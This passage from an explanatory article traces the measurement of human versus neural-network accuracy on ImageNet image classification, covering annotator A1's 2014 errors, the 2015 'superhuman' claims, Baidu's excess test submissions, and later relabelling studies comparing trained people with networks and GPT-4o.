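| Abstract depiction | none | 6 (6%) |
| Wrong stored label | about 5 | about 5 |

A1's largest group of errors came from fine-grained classes, such as breeds of dog or species of snake. He often made these errors even when the animal was in clear view. In the next largest group, he did not realise that the right class was among the 1,000, though it was usually obvious once someone pointed it out. GoogLeNet cannot make this kind of error, because it computes a score for every class on every image.

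Four more errors occurred because the example pictures showed too little of the variation within a class. If all 13 pictures of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, show a black dog, a labeller may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet was trained on roughly 1,200 images per class, which covered far more of this variation.

A1 made 22 of their 76 errors because they were unaware of a class or had seen too few examples of it, which has little to do with eyesight. The 28 fine-grained errors are harder to interpret. Telling two terriers apart requires seeing small differences in coat or ears, but also knowing which differences matter, and a dog-show judge would presumably have made fewer of these errors. If the fine-grained errors were mostly due to gaps in knowledge, about two thirds of A1's errors came from not knowing the classes well enough.

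GoogLeNet's errors were more often visual. It failed on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or sunglasses on a standing person, even when nothing else in the picture was on the list of categories. A1 made no errors of this kind. Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that people use context, and so can infer a quill from a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand. GoogLeNet also missed abstract depictions, such as drawings, plush toys, statues, a robotic scorpion and the shadow of a child on a swing. Less common problems included rotated pictures, extreme close-ups, and a plain container identifiable as face powder only by its printed words.

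The evidence about filters, which change a photograph's colours or contrast, is weaker. Thirteen of GoogLeNet's missed images had a filter, but the paper does not report how many of the images GoogLeNet got right also had one. If filters were equally common among those, filters would not explain the errors. The comparison with A1 helps a little, because only one of his missed images had a filter, and the organisers did not attribute that error to it.

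Both A1 and GoogLeNet made errors on pictures that contained several ImageNet classes. Many contained more than five, so even someone who recognised everything could use all five guesses without naming the stored label. A1 made half as many of these errors as GoogLeNet, perhaps because a person can often tell which object the photographer meant to show.

### What a more expert person might reach

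Russakovsky and colleagues expected that specialists would make fewer fine-grained errors and that more practice would reduce the errors from overlooked classes. They also predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs.

By 14 February 2015, researchers had reported error rates below 5.1% for several programs, and Karpathy added a note to his post. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote. "It lives on a tradeoff curve." The tradeoff was between effort and error. His own error rate was 5.1%, while his colleagues, who had almost no training and less patience, had error rates of up to 15%. From the kinds of error he had made, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic lower bound. On Google+ he also estimated, optimistically, that his own error rate would be about 3% without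 his "silly errors".

The post does not show how he reached these numbers, but they are reasonable given the error counts. Without the 28 fine-grained errors and the 18 errors from overlooked classes, A1 would have made 30 errors in 1,500 images, or 2.0%. To reach 3%, he would have had to avoid 31 of his 76 errors. Neither number comes from an experiment, and both assume that an expert would avoid these errors without making new ones.

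Expertise would not necessarily reduce errors on images with wrong labels. The organisers counted only about 5 such images in the sample, but in two later relabellings of the validation set, roughly 6% of the labels were judged wrong. If the test labels are no better, about 90 of A1's 1,500 images had a wrong label. He missed only 76 images in total, so he must then have included the wrong label among his guesses at least 14 times, and probably far more often. Having five guesses would have helped him do this, and so might the example pictures, which could contain the same mistakes. A specialist who was sure of the species and chose only the correct name would have been marked wrong on some of those images.

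## The claim of superhuman vision and later tests of it

A program first beat the 5.1% human error estimate in February 2015, about five months after Russakovsky and colleagues first posted it. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test set, and its subtitle included "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". The usual unit in a network of this kind outputs zero for any negative input, but the Microsoft team's units multiplied negative inputs by a slope that the network learned in training. The team also worked out how large the random starting weights should be for signals to keep their strength through many layers. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, and they got below 5.1% by combining six networks.

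In the same month, Google's *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.82%, also from a combination of networks, and cited Microsoft's 4.94% as the earlier result. The method rescales the inputs to each layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over each small batch of training images. With it, an existing network reached the same accuracy as before in a fourteenth of the training steps.

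Baidu came third. Its error was still 5.98% when He and colleagues wrote their paper. In May, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) reported 4.58% in *Deep Image*. They used a purpose-built computer with 144 graphics processors and many altered copies of the training photographs.

Some researchers described the human error figure more loosely than others. He and colleagues explained that it came from one well-trained annotator who labeled 1,500 images. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote of "the accuracy of human raters", in the plural, and Wu and colleagues wrote of "human recognition performance of 5.1%".

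### What became of Baidu's result

The organisers allowed each team two submissions a week, because every score reveals a little about the secret test labels. On 19 May 2015 they announced on ImageNet's website that an unnamed group had used several accounts to get round the limit. On 2 June they identified the group as Baidu's. Its team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November and 13 May, when the limit allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

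The organisers said Baidu's results might not be directly comparable with other teams'. A team with this many tries can submit slight variants and report the one that scores highest by chance, and it can use the test scores to decide which designs to pursue.

The advantage from luck can be estimated. If 200 entries all had a true error rate of 4.6%, their measured error rates on 100,000 images would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If their errors were also independent, the luckiest entry would score about 0.18 points below its true error rate. Baidu led Google by 0.24 points. Networks from one project fail on many of the same images, so luck probably contributed less than 0.18 points, but this estimate leaves out whatever the team learned about which designs worked.

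The organisers asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. The authors withdrew *Deep Image*, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission". Wu had signed an apology that the organisers published with their second notice. Baidu then dismissed Wu, the team's lead scientist, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

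### How strong the claim was

The case for superhuman performance in February 2015 therefore rests on Microsoft's and Google's results. Microsoft's error rate of 4.94% amounts to 74 errors in 1,500 images, and A1 made 76. The lead of 0.13 percentage points is less than a quarter of the standard error of A1's score, and both 4.94% and Google's 4.82% fall within A1's 95% interval of about 4.1% to 6.3%. A comparison on the same 1,500 images, like the one between A1 and GoogLeNet, would have been more precise, but He and colleagues compared A1's score on that sample with their own score on the full test set. The evidence at the time showed at most that the networks had matched A1.

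Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful in the text than in the title. They wrote that a better result on this dataset did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday categories such as those in PASCAL VOC. Their own network could name a coucal and a komondor, which most people could identify only as a bird and a dog, but it missed 49% of the test images of letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants.

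The statistical objection does not apply to later winners. The 2015 contest's winning error of 3.57% corresponds to about 54 errors in 1,500 images, and the 2017 winner's 2.25% to about 34. Both are below the lower end of A1's interval, so the programs beat A1 on this task and by this score by more than sampling error can explain. The 2017 figure is even below the 3% that Karpathy guessed a group of dedicated experts might reach. It was still unclear whether A1 was a good stand-in for people and whether top-5 error was a good measure of recognition.

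### Why five guesses flatter a classifier

The five-guess rule was meant for images with several objects, but Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that it also gives credit to programs that cannot tell similar classes apart. The challenge has five turtle classes: mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback and terrapin. A program that recognises a turtle but not its kind can list all five and get full marks.

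The human annotator A1 also had five guesses and could have used them to list several kinds of turtle. But a network produces five guesses automatically, whereas a person has to think of each alternative and find it in the list. Allowing five guesses probably helps the network more, though nobody has measured by how much.

Shankar and colleagues replaced top-5 error with multi-label accuracy. Each image has a set of labels that reviewers judged correct, and a single guess counts as right if it is in that set. "Desk", "screen" and "coffee mug" can all be right for one photograph, while "loggerhead" is wrong for a mud turtle. To build the sets, three of the researchers spent three months reviewing 182,597 predictions by 72 networks on 40,683 images. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images. The typical network's multi-label accuracy was 7.4 percentage points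 lower than its top-5 accuracy and 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy.

### Five people against the networks of 2020

The same team then made the most thorough measurement of human accuracy on ImageNet so far. Five people, labelled A to E, trained on 3,000 validation images that were not in the test. They practised on groups they found hard, such as terriers, monkeys and insects, with immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling classes apart and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. This training addressed the main causes of A1's errors. During the test, each person could consult the guide and 100 training pictures per class, compared with 13 per class for A1.

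The test had 2,000 images in random order. Half came from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a second test set that four of the same researchers had collected in 2019 by closely following the original procedure. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but some took up to 40 minutes. The team then mixed everyone's answers with networks' predictions and reviewed them without knowing which were human.

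| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
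| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original ImageNet images, the five people and the best network, FixRes, scored about the same. Three people scored higher than FixRes, which was pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, and two scored lower. Participant D got two more images right than FixRes. Participant E's lead has a p-value of 0.037 on McNemar's paired test, but that calculation doesn't adjust for E being chosen as the best of the five.

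All five people did better than the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points according to Shankar and colleagues. This suggests that the networks would have done worse than well-trained people if each side had been allowed one guess and reviewers had checked the labels. It does not invalidate the 2015 results, which used a different score and a less prepared person.

People and networks also failed on different images. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Leaving out the 118 dog classes raised the people's average accuracy on ImageNet by 1.9 points and FixRes's by about half a point. On the 590 object classes, the best person led the best network by 4.1 points on ImageNet and 10.7 on ImageNetV2. A1 and GoogLeNet had differed in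 much the same way in 2014.

### The drop on ImageNetV2

Every person's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was within a percentage point of their accuracy on ImageNet, while FixRes lost 5.9 points and ResNet-50 more than 8. Even person A, the least accurate of the five, did better than FixRes on ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues concluded that networks, unlike people, are sensitive to small changes in how a dataset is collected.

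Wrong labels could also explain the models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2. Volkov and colleagues estimated the error rate of its stored labels from images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. The shared answer disagreed with the corrected labels on 4.7% of such images in ImageNet, and with the stored labels on 11.2% of those in ImageNetV2. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 stored labels are wrong. These errors could explain part of the 11-point drop in top-1 accuracy that researchers first reported on ImageNetV2. They are a weaker explanation for the drops in the table, because Shankar and colleagues scored both sets against labels they had reviewed themselves. People's scores also held steady across the two sets, which is evidence that the new photographs are not simply harder.

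### Limits of the human measurement

All five labellers were authors of the study, since the researchers could not find others willing to put in the time. A, B and C had reviewed the labels of every test image during the first stage, then stayed away from the images for six months. D and E had never seen the images. E scored highest and D beat FixRes on both sets, so memory of the images can't explain the overall result.

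A harder problem is that the people who took the test also decided which answers were correct. If all five misunderstood a class in the same way, they would have marked their own wrong answers right and a network's correct answer wrong. Hiding the source of each answer prevents favouritism but not shared mistakes. Such mistakes could have inflated the people's scores on both sets, but they don't explain why the networks would do worse on one set than the other.

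The five scores also do not show what people in general can do. They span more than five points among people with the same training, and Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise them further.

### Networks pull ahead on the average

Two years later, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a leading network with three billion parameters, made on the 20,000 validation images with reviewed labels. A panel of five researchers checked all 676 and threw out 298 (44%) because the network's answer was right or arguable, or the stored label was faulty. In the case that gave the paper its title, the label was "dough" and the network's answer was "bagel".

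Some decisions required research. When the network called a yellow car a taxi, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what taxis there look like, and accepted the answer because the car matched.

That left 378 confirmed mistakes. The panel rated about 40% of these (about 23% of the original 676) as major, meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

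The researchers also rescored the best of Shankar's five labellers, E, on the updated labels, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Human E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |

Both networks now scored higher than E overall, ViT-3B by four images, which is no real difference, and Greedy Soups by twelve. The networks led because they were better at animals and other organisms. E was still slightly ahead on objects, by about one image over Greedy Soups.

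The comparison favors the networks in one respect. The panel reviewed the labels only for images that a network had got wrong, so it reconsidered E's mistakes only on those images. A full review might have raised E's score a little. Still, people no longer had their 2020 lead on the original images, at least over the best networks and by this score.

Vasudevan and colleagues also assembled 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. A fifth model, CoCa, fine-tuned on ImageNet, got 42 of them right. Because the images were chosen for the first four models' mistakes, CoCa's score is better evidence that different models fail on different images than of a general gap between models and people.

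### Trained annotators and GPT-4o

By 2026, annotators were using models to check their own labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, from the Czech Technical University, rechecked 2,972 images on which its new labels excluded the original one. For each image, annotators saw four answers in random order, with their sources hidden: GPT-4o's, another model's, the paper's first labels and the original ImageNet label.

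When GPT-4o gave a valid answer that disagreed with the team's first labels, annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs in 52.6% of cases with one new label and 49.5% of cases with several.

The team chose images on which people had already disagreed with the stored label, so the images were unusually hard or ambiguous, and the result doesn't show that GPT-4o was as accurate as the annotators. Over the full set of 31,250 images in the study, GPT-4o scored 82.4% on the first-pass labels, while the best network trained on ImageNet, EVA-02, scored 90.0%. The result is better evidence that a person's first answer on a difficult image is often not the one they would give after seeing a good alternative. A human baseline therefore depends on which of those answers is counted.

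Volkov and colleagues went further and concluded that a language model alone now labels images better than crowd workers who lack substantial training. They based this on their experience annotating and did not compare the two directly. Neither study scored people on the full 1,000-class task, whereas Shankar and colleagues had.

E's human score of 97.3% can't be compared directly with EVA-02's 91.4% on Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, because the two tests were graded differently. Shankar's reviewers judged proposed answers one by one and could accept any that seemed defensible, whereas Volkov's annotators fixed the list of labels before scoring the models. To compare a person with EVA-02, someone would have to take the test again under the new labels.

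The new labels can be used to check one weakness from 2014, when GoogLeNet missed drawings, toys and statues that A1 recognised easily. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 images in which the only valid class appears as a toy, drawing or other imitation. All ten models they tested scored lower on these than on single-class images overall, by 1.3 to 9.8 points. Models have improved more at reading text. On 284 images that can be classified only by reading the text in them, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, about nine points above its score on single-class images overall. EfficientNetV2, trained only on labelled images, scored nearly seven points below its overall single-class score.
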